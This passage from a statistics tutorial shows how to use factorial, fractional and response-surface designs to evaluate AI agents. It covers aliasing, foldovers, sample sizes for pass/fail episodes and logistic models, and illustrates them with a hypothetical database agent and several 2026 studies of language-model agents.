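AC, which is also BD: 55 − 90 = −35 points

The other four contrasts are zero. Neither A nor C does harm alone, yet each has a main effect as large as their interaction. The interaction could be between length and hidden state or between tools and shared names, and the two possibilities call for different remedies.

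At resolution III, the same failure can make a factor that has no effect look harmful. If the evaluator tested only A, B and C in four cells, with B = AC, then B would be high in the failing cell and in one successful cell, and low in the other two. Its apparent effect would be (90 + 20)/2 − 90 = −35 points, and the evaluator might remove tools that never caused a problem.

### Extra cells that separate the two interactions

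Running the other eight cells, those with D = −ABC, would complete the full design and settle the matter. NIST describes a cheaper option with only four new cells. The evaluator takes the four cells in which A is low and switches A to high, leaving B, C and D as they were. Three possible explanations of the original results predict different success rates in the new cells:

| New cell (A always high) | Long task and hidden state cause failure together | A and C add up, and BD replaces AC | Long tasks fail when B and D match |
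|---|---|---|---|
| B−, C−, D− | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| B+, C−, D+ | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| B−, C+, D+ | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| B+, C+, D− | 20% | 55% | 90% |

The second explanation cannot be exactly right, because it would put the success rate at 125% in two of the untested short-task cells. The third has no such problem and fits all eight original cells. Under it, hidden state (C) has no effect, and the apparent effect of C would really be the three-factor interaction ABD. The rule is odd, but an evaluator who merely assumes that such interactions are absent has not ruled it out.

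If the new rates are 90%, 90%, 20% and 20%, the evaluator has all eight combinations of B, C and D for long tasks. Success averages 55% both in the four cells where B and D match and in the four where they differ, so BD has no effect on long tasks. The −35 points therefore come from AC, unless BD matters only for short tasks. Running only the cell with A, C and D high and B low would also distinguish the three explanations, which predict about 4, 11 and 18 successes in 20 episodes there.

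More generally, the 12-cell design separates all six two-factor interactions from one another, but NIST notes that its imbalance leaves each estimate only as precise as it would be from eight balanced runs. NIST also includes a term for any difference between the two batches of runs. Agent evaluators have particular reason to include this term, since a provider may have updated the model between batches.

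Statisticians call such additions *foldovers*. NIST's *Improving fractional factorial design resolution* distinguishes partial foldovers, like the one above, from a mirror-image foldover, which reverses every sign in the design. *Foldover Plans for Factorial Designs* (2003) explains that a mirror-image foldover usually raises a resolution III design to resolution IV, so that main effects are no longer confounded with two-factor interactions. It would be useless in the database experiment because the evaluator would only repeat the same eight cells. Reversing the signs in cell 1 gives cell 8, reversing those in cell 2 gives cell 7, and so on.

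Extra runs can also check a prediction from the fraction. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, studied four additions, such as a search tool and a file checker, to a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. They used the same kind of half-fraction. The combination predicted to be best was not among the eight they had run, so they ran it too. An evaluator looking for failures can do the same with the combination predicted to be worst.

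### Screening up to eleven factors in twelve cells

Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a family of still smaller designs in 1946. The number of cells only has to be a multiple of four, not a power of two, so an experimenter can screen up to 11 factors in 12 cells instead of the full 2,048. All these designs have resolution III.

Each effect in the half-fraction has one exact alias, whereas each two-factor interaction in the 12-cell Plackett–Burman design is partly aliased with the main effects of all the other factors. Suppose the same failure occurs in a test of 11 factors, with A and C as the first two. Both are high in three of the 12 cells, so success is 20% in those three and 90% in the rest. A and C again have estimated effects of −35 points. Each of the nine harmless factors is high in one or two of the three failing cells, so it appears to have an effect of about +12 or −12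 points, respectively.

The screen has still ranked the right two factors first, and a follow-up experiment on A and C would find the interaction. But a 12-point effect is not necessarily real. The ranking is also less reliable if several interactions overlap or failure requires three conditions at once.

### The assumptions behind fractions

Because a fraction leaves effects mixed together, an experimenter needs some reason to attribute each result to one effect and not its alias. Three general assumptions supply it:

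- *Sparsity*: only a few of the possible effects are large.
- *Hierarchy*: main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions.
- *Heredity*: a large interaction usually involves factors that also have large main effects.

Hierarchy is the reason for treating A + BCD as the effect of A. In the database example, heredity correctly suggests that AC is a better explanation than BD, since A and C have large main effects while B and D have none. But hierarchy holds only weakly there, because the AC interaction is as large as the main effect of A or C.

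The best-known evidence for these assumptions comes from Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), who reanalysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. They classed 41% of main effects as active, meaning large enough to stand out from the noise, compared with 11% of two-factor interactions and about 7% of three-factor interactions. The data also supported heredity. About a third of two-factor interactions were active when both factors had active main effects, compared with around 5% when only one did and below 1% when neither did.

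These percentages support the assumptions as tendencies, but interactions are not rare. Ten factors have ten main effects and 45 two-factor interactions. At the same rates, about four main effects and five interactions would be active, so a design that ignored interactions would miss more than half of the active effects.

None of the data concern AI agents, and another pattern in them suggests caution about applying them to agents. Li's doctoral thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, uses the same 113 data sets and reports that most active two-factor interactions were synergistic. The interaction usually raised the response further when experimenters used main effects to raise it, as with the SKF bearing, and usually made the drop smaller when they used main effects to lower it. The database agent has the opposite pattern, because combining two difficulties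 makes the drop larger than the main effects predict. If agents often fail this way, the engineering data may be a poor guide to their interactions.

Some evidence comes from agents, although it concerns their components rather than their environment. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, including planning and tool use. A model with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variance in performance, and it did clearly better than a model with all the pairwise interactions on a standard criterion that penalises extra terms. This fits sparsity and hierarchy. However, some components lowered performance on their own but raised it in particular combinations, so adding whichever component looked best at each step was unreliable.

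A high percentage of explained variance can hide the kind of failure an evaluator most wants to find. In the database example, main effects explain two-thirds of the variance across the 16 cells, although neither factor has an effect on its own. The main-effects model would predict a success rate of 37.5% for long tasks with hidden state, when the true rate is 20%. It would predict an impossible 107.5% when both factors are low.

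### A half-fraction on GPT-6 Luna

Anand and colleagues ran a 2^(4−1) design of resolution IV on GPT-6 Luna, using the eight-operation workflow described earlier. With two task seeds in each of eight cells, they had 16 episodes, of which the model completed eight. The differences in success were:

| Factor | Levels compared | Successes at each level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 8 vs 2 | 3/8 vs 5/8 | −25 points |
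| Candidate count | 8 vs 2 | 6/8 vs 2/8 | +50 points |
| Register width | 8 vs 1 | 5/8 vs 3/8 | +25 points |
| Snapshots | on vs off | 6/8 vs 2/8 | +50 points |

Anand and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only. Anyone who concluded from them that snapshots help and deep dependencies hurt would also have to explain why the model did so much better with more wrong candidates to choose from. There are two reasons to draw no conclusion from the differences.

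The first is the sample size. Changing the outcome of one episode moves every difference by 12.5 points, and each difference has a standard error of about 25 points. If no factor had any effect and the eight successes fell at random among the 16 episodes, any given factor would still show a difference of at least 50 points in either direction about 13% of the time. If the four differences were independent, at least one would be that large about 40% of the time, and two or more about 10% of the time. The true chances may be higher, because the 16 episodes used only two task seeds. In a separate pilot with three episodes per level, the model did slightly better at depth 8 than at depth 1, the opposite of the result here.

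The second reason is aliasing, which more episodes in the same eight cells would not remove. Each main effect shares a column with the interaction among the other three factors. Such interactions are often small in engineering, but they can be very large in this workflow. One of the reference programs stores only two registers and checks only four candidates before guessing. Across the full design, depth changes its success by about 0.1 points, but candidate count, register width and snapshots interact strongly. The program almost always succeeds with two candidates, unless it must track eight registers without snapshots, and almost always fails with eight candidates, regardless of the other settings.

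Anand and colleagues measure this three-factor interaction as 95 points, without any halving. The scale used in this section divides that by four, giving about 24 points. An evaluator who tested the program with the half-fraction would therefore estimate a depth effect of about 24 points, positive or negative depending on which half they ran, even though depth does not affect the program. GPT-6 Luna's estimated depth effect was −25. There is no evidence that the model fails in the same way as the program, but the half-fraction could not rule it out.

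The same 16 episodes could have covered each of the 16 cells once. That would have removed the aliasing, though the sample would still have been far too small.

### A half-fraction with clearer results

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five factors in small language models. The factors were ingredients of the models, such as a different training algorithm, rather than features of an environment. The response was loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The resolution V design used 16 of the 32 possible combinations, and Sengupta trained two models from scratch for each.

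The largest main effect was a reduction in loss of 0.0964 in the first set of runs and 0.1001 in the second. No main effect differed by more than about 0.004 between the two sets. Two repeats were enough because loss is a precise measurement. A single agent episode gives only a success or a failure, so an agent evaluator needs many more repeats.

Repeating the runs also corrected the estimate of noise. With one run per combination, a model with all main effects and two-factor interactions has 16 coefficients for 16 results, which leaves no data for estimating noise. Sengupta first used a standard method that infers noise from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming that most are negligible. In this experiment many were real, so the method's estimate was nearly six times the noise later measured from repeated runs, and several real effects looked like chance.

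However, repeating the runs could not separate aliases. The largest interaction, between the training algorithm and a change to the attention layers, could instead be an interaction among the other three ingredients. Sengupta also could not say whether removing an extra gate in the attention layers would help, because the best combination tested had all five ingredients and the fraction did not include the same combination without the gate. The gate's main effect was close to zero, although adding it alone to the basic model had reduced loss by 0.019. In an agent experiment too, a main effect near zero does not show that a factor is harmless in every cell.

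### Random and restricted combinations

An evaluator who does not trust any fixed fraction can choose the combinations at random. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) studies designs in which each experimental unit independently receives each treatment with some probability. It proves that when interactions involve at most a limited number of treatments, a probability of one half is close to optimal, whatever that limit is. The proof assumes a continuous response with normally distributed noise, which pass/fail results do not have, but an evaluator can easily apply the procedure to an agent by tossing a coin for each factor before each episode.

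If coin tosses set the levels of ten two-level factors in each of 400 episodes, the episodes would cover about 330 of the 1,024 combinations. Effects would no longer be perfectly aliased in pairs, but their estimates would be slightly correlated by chance. The evaluator would still have to make assumptions about interactions, because including interactions of every order would mean estimating 1,024 quantities from 400 episodes. A model with only the average, ten main effects and 45 two-factor interactions has 56 quantities, which 400 episodes might estimate roughly.

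Sometimes a combination is impossible in the environment, like the schedule with one slot and 25 decoys. Omitting a cell from a fraction can leave too few results to estimate every quantity. If one of the eight cells in the database design were impossible, seven results would remain for eight quantities, so the evaluator would need to change a level or choose a different set of cells.

*TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) addresses a stricter case, where every run must switch on exactly the same number of factors. Its example is a language model prompt that has room for only a few optional components, such as worked examples and instructions to check the answer. An agent evaluator would face the same restriction if every task had to include exactly three of six reference documents, to keep the amount of reading constant. No ordinary full or fractional factorial design satisfies this rule,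 because those designs include runs with different numbers of factors switched on.

Xie and colleagues instead balance how often each factor appears and how often each pair appears together. If n runs each switch on k of p factors, the averages are

appearances per factor = nk/p

appearances per pair = nk(k − 1)/(p(p − 1)).

Six documents taken three at a time give 20 possible combinations. An evaluator can choose ten of these so that every document appears in exactly five runs and every pair of documents in exactly two. Perfect balance is impossible when the average number of runs per document or per pair is not a whole number, and sometimes even when both are. In those cases, an algorithm can swap factors within runs to get as close to balance as it can. Because every run contains three documents, adding one always means removing another. The experiment can therefore show that one document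 helps more than another, but not how much the agent would gain from an extra document with nothing taken away.

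## How many episodes to run and how to read interactions

After choosing the cells, the evaluator still has to decide how many episodes to run in them and how to interpret the differences between them.

### The error of an effect

Suppose an evaluator runs N pass/fail episodes in a balanced design with two-level factors. Each factor is high in half of the episodes and low in the other half, so a main effect is the difference between two success rates, each from N/2 episodes. If the true rate is p, an estimate from n independent episodes has variance p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/(4n). The variances of the two rates add up:

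variance of a main effect ≤ 1/(4 × N/2) + 1/(4 × N/2) = 1/N

standard error ≤ 1/√N

The standard error is therefore at most 10 percentage points with 100 episodes and 5 points with 400. The number of factors does not appear in the formula, because every factor divides the same N episodes into two halves.

A standard test treats an effect as real if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to get that far 80% of the time, the true effect has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. A 20-point main effect therefore needs

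N = (2.80/0.20)² = 196 episodes.

A difference of differences compares four success rates, each from N/4 episodes. Its variance is at most 4 × 1/(4 × N/4) = 4/N, so its standard error is twice as large, and a 20-point interaction needs four times as many episodes, or 784. Halving the interaction, as many textbooks do, makes no difference to this, because the effect and its error both shrink by half. Each further factor in the interaction multiplies the requirement by four again:

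| Size of effect | Main effect | Two-factor interaction | Three-factor interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 88 | 349 | 1,394 |
| 20 points | 196 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The interactions that matter most to an evaluator are often much larger than this. Detecting the database agent's 60-point interaction between task length and hidden state takes only about 88 episodes, or 22 in each of the four cells.

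These are worst-case numbers, since success rates far from 50% vary less. In a balanced design the standard error of a main effect is

√(4 × average of p(1 − p) over the cells / N).

For the database agent, with rates of 90%, 85%, 85% and 20%, 400 episodes give a standard error of 3.6 points, not 5.

*Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for cells of unequal size and applies it to a study of discrimination. Each of 96 Californian lawyers received an email from an apparent client whose race, gender and income varied, with 12 lawyers in each of the eight combinations. Lawyers replied to apparently white clients 18.75 percentage points more often. The standard error was 9.2 points, close to the largest possible with 96 lawyers, which is 1/√96, or 10.2 points. The p-value was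 0.04, rising to 0.29 after a Bonferroni correction for testing seven effects at once. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, an identical study would detect it 53% of the time.

The same correction for seven effects would raise the number of episodes from the 196 above to about 312. Pashley and colleagues prefer the uncorrected test for screening, because the correction makes real effects harder to find. That is reasonable for an evaluator who will run a follow-up experiment on the factors that look important, but one who reports the screen as the final result should apply the correction.

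### Tasks and seeds as blocks

Each lawyer could receive only one version of the email, but an evaluator can give an agent the same task in every cell because the agent normally starts each episode with no memory of the last one. The episodes on that task form a *block*, a group that shares everything except the levels of the factors. Comparing episodes within a block removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. A random seed that fixes the starting values and labels of a generated task can also define a block.

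Running two prompts on the same problems gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) had five OpenAI models write the same 164 short Python functions under 27 prompts. GPT-4o-mini solved 82.9% of the problems under one prompt and 73.2% under another. The published figures imply that it solved 22 problems only under the first prompt and 6 only under the second. The other 136 had the same outcome under both. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 28 problems whose outcome changed. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.5 if each prompt had used a separate set of 164 problems. Without pairing, the same precision would have taken about twice as many problems per prompt.

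Repeating a task within a cell is less valuable. Suppose each cell contains m tasks with r attempts at each, and write ρ for the correlation between two attempts at the same task. For estimating the success rate in the cell, the episodes are worth about

mr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks make 200 episodes, but with ρ = 0.5 they are worth only 36. If the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, ρ is 1 and the 200 episodes are worth 20. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually add tasks before adding repeats. Repeats make sense when new tasks are expensive to build, or when the question is whether the agent fails consistently on a particular task.

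Running every task in every cell cancels differences in task difficulty, but the same factor may lower success more on some tasks than on others. To allow for this, the evaluator subtracts each task's success rate at the factor's low level from its rate at the high level. The average of these differences is the main effect, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

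Anand and colleagues use a *bootstrap* for the same purpose. Their main experiment has 393,216 episodes, but these come from only 256 seeds. To get an interval for an effect, they draw 256 seeds at random, with repetition allowed, keep all the episodes from each seed together, and recalculate the effect. They do this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### What zero successes mean

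The reference program that picks a random order has an expected success rate of 1 in 70, or 1.43%, at depth 2 in the barriers arrangement, but it failed on all 256 seeds. The probability of that is (69/70)^256, or about 2.5%, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

The bootstrap fails here, because any resample of 256 failures is another 256 failures, and the interval has zero width. Anand and colleagues therefore also report Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that still works at zero. With no successes in n independent episodes, the upper end of the 95% interval is

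3.84/(n + 3.84),

which for 256 episodes is 1.48%, just above the true rate. A common rule of thumb, 3/n, gives 1.17% and narrowly misses it, as a 95% limit sometimes will.

An analyst could also misread the zero by counting the same evidence several times. The program failed 6,144 times across the 24 cells with this depth and arrangement. However, the number of candidates, the number of registers and the snapshots do not affect it, and it made the same random choices in all 24 cells, so each cell repeated the same results. Treating the 6,144 failures as independent would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.06%, less than a twentieth of the true rate.

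Even an agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 episodes could have a true success rate as low as 84%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in a cell is at least 95%, the evaluator needs 59 successes in a row on independent tasks, or 299 to show that it is at least 99%.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Suppose an agent succeeds 98% of the time under the easiest conditions, and each of two factors alone lowers this to 88%. If the factors do not interact, how often should the agent succeed when both are present?

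If the percentage-point losses add up, the success rate with both factors is 98 − 10 − 10 = 78%. But analysts often work with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A rate of 98% corresponds to odds of 49 to 1, and 88% to odds of about 7.3 to 1, so each factor divides the odds by 6.7. Dividing by 6.7 twice leaves odds of about 1.1 to 1, or a success rate of 52%.

If the agent succeeds 52% of the time with both factors, an analyst using percentage points will report an interaction of about −26 points, and one using odds will report none. Both descriptions are correct. Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra failures users will see. Odds are often more convenient for prediction, because they never imply a success rate above 100% or below 0%.

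Some interactions appear on both the additive scale and the odds scale. For the database agent with long tasks and hidden state, adding the separate effects predicts 80% success and multiplying the odds predicts 78%, but the agent succeeds only 20% of the time. Two factors also interact on both scales when one factor helps at one level of the other and hurts at the other level.

*Logistic regression* is the standard way to analyse pass/fail results in terms of odds. It models the logarithm of the odds as a sum. With x₁ = 1 for long tasks, x₂ = 1 for hidden state, and 0 otherwise:

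log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

For the database agent, β₀ is 2.20, β₁ and β₂ are both −0.46, and the interaction β₁₂ is −2.66. Software that codes the levels as −1 and +1 will give an interaction coefficient a quarter of that size. In a model without the interaction term, the effects add on the log-odds scale, so the model will badly overestimate success in the worst cell.

To allow for blocks, the analyst can add a term uᵢ for each task i:

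log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + uᵢ

This is a *mixed-effects model*. It treats the uᵢ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they spread, so hard tasks do not distort the effects of the factors. The model can also let β₁ and β₂ vary from task to task. Leaving that variation out can make the effects look more certain than they are. In *More Is Not Always Better*, an agent with only tool use succeeded on 19 questions that it failed with four more components added. Planning disrupted 84% of these questions, memory and reflection 68% each, and structured reasoning 58%, so no single component disrupted all of them. A handful of tasks is too little data to estimate these spreads, so the simple differences per task are safer in that case.

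### When a factor separates successes from failures

Logistic regression fails when a factor predicts the outcome perfectly. Suppose an agent succeeds in all 20 episodes at one level of the factor and fails in all 20 at the other. A larger coefficient always fits these results slightly better, so no finite value is best. The software typically stops at a very large coefficient with an enormous standard error, so the strongest effect in the experiment may come out as not significant on the usual test.

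Separation happens fairly often in agent experiments. For example, Scan-1, the program that checks one candidate before guessing, completed every task with two candidates and none with eight. Separation also becomes more likely as the analyst adds interactions, because a single cell with only successes or only failures can be enough to cause it.

A quick remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to every cell. For the 20 episodes at each level, this gives a difference in log-odds of 2 × log(20.5/0.5), or 7.4. With 200 episodes at each level and the same perfect split, it gives 12.0. The estimate grows with the sample because the results only show that the effect is large, not how large. David Firth's penalised method, published in 1993, extends the idea to models with many factors. A Bayesian analysis with a prior that discourages extreme coefficients works similarly. The evaluator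 should also report the raw counts, since 20 out of 20 against 0 out of 20 clearly shows that the factor matters.

### Strengths that offset weaknesses

A logistic model with only main effects contains an assumption about how agents work: a large enough advantage in one respect can make up for a disadvantage in another. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, describe models with and without this assumption. They compare each of an agent's abilities with the demand that the task places on it. Write m₁ and m₂ for the margins by which two abilities exceed their demands, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. If strengths offset weaknesses, a simple model is

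P = σ(m₁ + m₂).

If the task requires both abilities, the probabilities multiply:

P = σ(m₁) × σ(m₂).

| Margins | Strengths offset weaknesses | Both abilities necessary |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | 98% | 78% |
| +4 and −2 | 88% | 12% |

In the second row, the agent would have a 12% chance of success even if its stronger ability were perfect, so its weaker ability almost entirely determines the outcome.

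Burden and colleagues applied the product form to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search a simulated arena for a reward. They chose this form because an agent needs to both see the reward and navigate to it. They inferred each agent's navigation and visual ability from its results on 69 tasks that varied the reward's size, distance and position. An agent that finds small rewards nearby but fails to reach large ones far away probably has a navigation problem. This inference requires tasks that vary the visual and navigation demands separately, because otherwise their effects cannot be told apart, like aliased effects in a fractional design. It also requires each agent to have both successes and failures. The estimates for the best and worst agents were at the ends of the scale because no task was hard or easy enough to place them more precisely.

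The product form gives a third answer to the earlier question. If two factors strain separate abilities, each multiplies the success rate, so two factors that each lower it from 98% to 88% would together lower it to 0.88²/0.98, or 79%. A result of 52% would then suggest that both factors strain the same ability. For the database agent, the product form predicts 80% with long tasks and hidden state, but the actual rate is 20%. Both factors may burden the agent's memory of its own changes. A long task involves more changes, but the agent only has to remember them when the environment hides the state. To test this, the evaluator could give the agent a notepad, or vary the number of records that change while keeping the number of steps the same.

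### Floors and ceilings in the interactions

Some of the largest interactions that Anand and colleagues measured arise because one missing resource is enough to make a program fail. Cache-2, which stores two registers, has these success rates:

| | 1 register in use | 8 registers in use |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots on | 100% | 100% |
| Snapshots off | 100% | about 1% |

The interaction between register width and snapshots is about −99 points in both task arrangements, without halving. (An appendix table puts it at −98.)

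The sign of an interaction can be misleading when success rates are near zero. With two candidates, a program that stores two registers and checks only four candidates loses about half its successes when the number of registers rises from one to eight, averaged over snapshots on and off. With eight candidates, it already fails almost every task, so adding registers can do little further harm. This makes the interaction between the number of candidates and register width positive, at about 48 points, even though extra candidates don't protect the program against a larger state.

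Anand and colleagues attribute the large interactions partly to such floors and ceilings, because restoring one resource hardly matters while the lack of another still prevents success. An evaluator who finds a large interaction should therefore look at the success rate in each cell before explaining it. Anand and colleagues estimated 176 interactions without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they present the analysis as exploratory. It covers only the programs, because the language-model runs were too small, or failed too often, to estimate interactions.

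### Four factorial studies

Four 2026 studies of language models illustrate these problems, although three of them mostly varied the agent or its instructions. One of the four, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), tested tools for translating mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

| Study | Design | What varied | Environmental factors |
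|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2³, 400 theorems in each cell | three kinds of tool | none |
| *More Is Not Always Better* | 2⁵, 100 questions in each cell | five agent components | none |
| Jadhav and colleagues | 3³, 164 problems in each cell | output format, persona and urgency | none, unless the wording of the user's request counts |
| *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* | 144 cells, one run in each | agent, effort, task, target metric, data | task, target metric and data |

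Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the statements of 400 graduate-level theorems. A translation succeeded if it compiled and two judge models both found it faithful to the original. The tools were a specialised translation model, a search tool for looking up definitions, and feedback from the Lean compiler. The success rates were:

| Other tools | No compiler feedback | Compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
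| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Translator | 24.5% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33% | 62% |
| Both | 36% | 60.5% |

Feedback had a main effect of +32.3 points, search +6.8 and the translator +0.9. But search raised success by 12.4 points without feedback and by only 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1 points. The interaction also appears when success is measured in odds, which search multiplied by about 1.9 without feedback and by 1.05 with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tools overlap, because compiler errors already reveal many of the names and types that the agent would otherwise look up. The agent's logs fit this explanation, since adding search to compiler feedback alone cut calls to the compiler by 30%.

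The translator helped by 3.9 points without feedback and hurt by 2.0 with it, but this interaction of −5.9 points is less certain. If the 3,200 results were independent, a 95% interval would extend about 3.2 points either side of a main effect and 6.5 either side of an interaction. Pairing by theorem could narrow the interval for the interaction, but the published intervals for the main effects are about as wide as the unpaired calculation predicts. Also, the cell with no tools uses a single answer from the model, while the other seven use an agent that works in a loop, so part of any difference from that cell could come from the loop.

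In *More Is Not Always Better*, a small Llama model answered questions that require facts from several documents. Main effects explained 91.6% of the variance in its scores, and the scores imply that tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the total. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.204 with tool use and 0.043 without it. The tool instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer, which partly explains why agents without them scored so close to zero. Because half of the component combinations scored near zero, the high share of variance explained by main effects is weak evidence that the components do not interact.

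The same study shows why striking results should be checked with new runs. In the first sweep, tool use alone had the best score of all 32 combinations, 0.284. Over ten random seeds, it averaged only 0.233, because the top score in a large comparison is usually partly luck. It still beat the agent with all five components, which averaged 0.177. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection shrank even more. In the first sweep, each lowered the score when added to tool use, but adding both nearly restored it, giving an interaction of 0.284 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.271 = 0.126. With the ten-seed averages, the interaction was 0.233 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.220 = 0.045.

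Jadhav and colleagues tested single-turn code generation, not agents. They crossed three output formats (free, JSON and XML) with three personas and three levels of urgency. For GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations that changed all three factors scored lower than predicted by adding the effects of the separate changes, by 7.6 points on average. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, for JSON with an expert persona and moderate urgency. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did slightly better than predicted.

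They call these shortfalls "degradation", but a score below the prediction does not necessarily mean that the constraints made the model worse. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.2% of the problems under its worst combination, almost the same as the 73.8% it solved with no constraints. The prediction was 85.4% because JSON alone and moderate urgency alone had each raised the score, and the prediction adds these gains together, less a small loss from the expert persona. Adding gains in this way becomes less plausible as scores approach their maximum. For GPT-4o, some predictions reached 94.5%, although its best result under any of the 27 prompts was 87.8%.

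The eight shortfalls are not independent confirmations either. Write Y₀ for the success rate with no constraints, Y_f, Y_p and Y_u for the rates with only the format, persona or urgency changed, and Y_fpu for the rate with all three. The interaction that Jadhav and colleagues calculate is

Y_fpu − Y_f − Y_p − Y_u + 2Y₀.

This combines the two-factor interactions with the three-factor one, and it counts the baseline twice in all eight cases. The baseline's standard error is about 3.4 points, so it alone contributes an error of nearly 7 points to every estimate, in the same direction each time. Using the same problems under every prompt cancels some of this error, but an unusually low baseline could still make all eight interactions look negative. The strongest reported test for GPT-4o-mini, with p = 0.004, compares the best single change with the worst combination, and picking the extremes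 makes a difference look more convincing than it is. The more natural comparison, between JSON alone and the same combination, gives p = 0.076.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* is the only one of the four that varied the agent's surroundings. In it, two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, built models of how people play a word game. The factors included the task, the metric to optimise, which third of the game sessions was held back for scoring, and whether the agent saw all or half of the remaining data. Each combination of settings was run only once, so noise can't be measured from repeats. The analysis therefore treats the data factors as blocks and assumes that extra reasoning effort has the same effect in every block. For each agent, task and metric, there are 18 runs and 6 coefficients, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom for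 estimating noise. If the effect of reasoning effort does differ between blocks, the noise estimate will include some of that interaction.

More reasoning effort most clearly increased resource use. The median number of new tokens rose from about 29,000 to 92,000 for Claude Code and from 70,000 to 171,000 for Codex, while performance improved on only two of the four metrics. Halving the data clearly hurt only one metric, the similarity between simulated and real players. Eighteen runs can be informative here because most of the responses are continuous measurements. With pass/fail results, a main effect estimated from 18 episodes could have a standard error of 24 percentage points, and the effect would need to be about 66 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

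## Fitting a response surface and reading the threshold from it

An experiment with two levels per factor can show that task length matters, but it can't locate the length at which an agent stops being reliable. With hidden state, the database agent succeeded on 85% of 10-step tasks and 20% of 40-step tasks, so its 50% threshold lies between 10 and 40 steps. Linear interpolation between the two success rates puts the threshold at 26 steps, while linear interpolation of the log-odds against the logarithm of length puts it at 22. If success held at 85% and then dropped abruptly, the threshold could be anywhere in the range. Adding an interaction term doesn't help, because it changes the slope of each line but keeps the line straight.

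Locating the threshold therefore takes at least a third level and a formula that allows curvature.

### The second-order model

The usual formula adds a squared term for each factor. Analysts first code every numerical factor so that its low level is −1, its midpoint 0 and its high level +1:

x = (value − midpoint) / (half the range).

With two factors and pass/fail results, the model is

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂² + β₁₂x₁x₂.

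The linear terms give the slope at the centre of the tested range, the squared terms let the surface bend along each factor, and the product term is the interaction. For a continuous response, such as the number of operations completed, the same right-hand side predicts the average response directly. A model with k factors has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, so two factors need 6 and five need 21.

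The scale used for a factor also affects how much curvature the surface needs. If doubling a task's length does about the same harm at any length, the evaluator should code length by its logarithm. Levels of 10, 20 and 40 steps then become −1, 0 and +1 through x₁ = log₂(steps/20).

A squared term can make the fitted curve turn back up when the agent's real success rate does not. Suppose the fitted log-odds of success for one factor are 1 − 3x + 2x². They fall until x = 0.75 and then rise, so the predicted success rate drops to 50% at x = 0.5 and returns to 50% at x = 1. This would mean that the agent recovers on the hardest tasks. Such a recovery is usually an artefact of the formula, and the evaluator can check for it by comparing the curve with the raw success rates at the factor's high level.

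### Building a central composite design

The standard set of cells for this model is the *central composite design*, which an evaluator can build in stages. Suppose a second hypothetical agent faces two numerical factors, task length (10 to 40 steps, coded as above) and irrelevant tools (0 to 20). The evaluator starts with the four corners, which are an ordinary 2×2 factorial, and finds these success rates:

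| | No irrelevant tools (x₂ = −1) | 20 irrelevant tools (x₂ = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (x₁ = −1) | 95.3% | 88.1% |
| 40 steps (x₁ = +1) | 73.1% | 1.8% |

The next cell is the centre, with 20 steps and 10 tools, which tests for curvature. Each squared term equals 1 at every corner and 0 at the centre, and averaging the corners cancels the linear and product terms. The log-odds at the centre minus the corners' average therefore estimates −(β₁₁ + β₂₂). Here the corners have log-odds of 3, 2, 1 and −4, which average 0.5. If the agent succeeds 62.2% of the time at the centre, the log-odds there are also 0.5, and the test shows no curvature.

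The comparison has to use log-odds, because the success rate follows an S-shaped curve even when the log-odds change linearly. If the success rate is 98% at one end of a range and 50% at the other, the average of the two is 74%, but a straight line in log-odds gives 87.5% at the midpoint.

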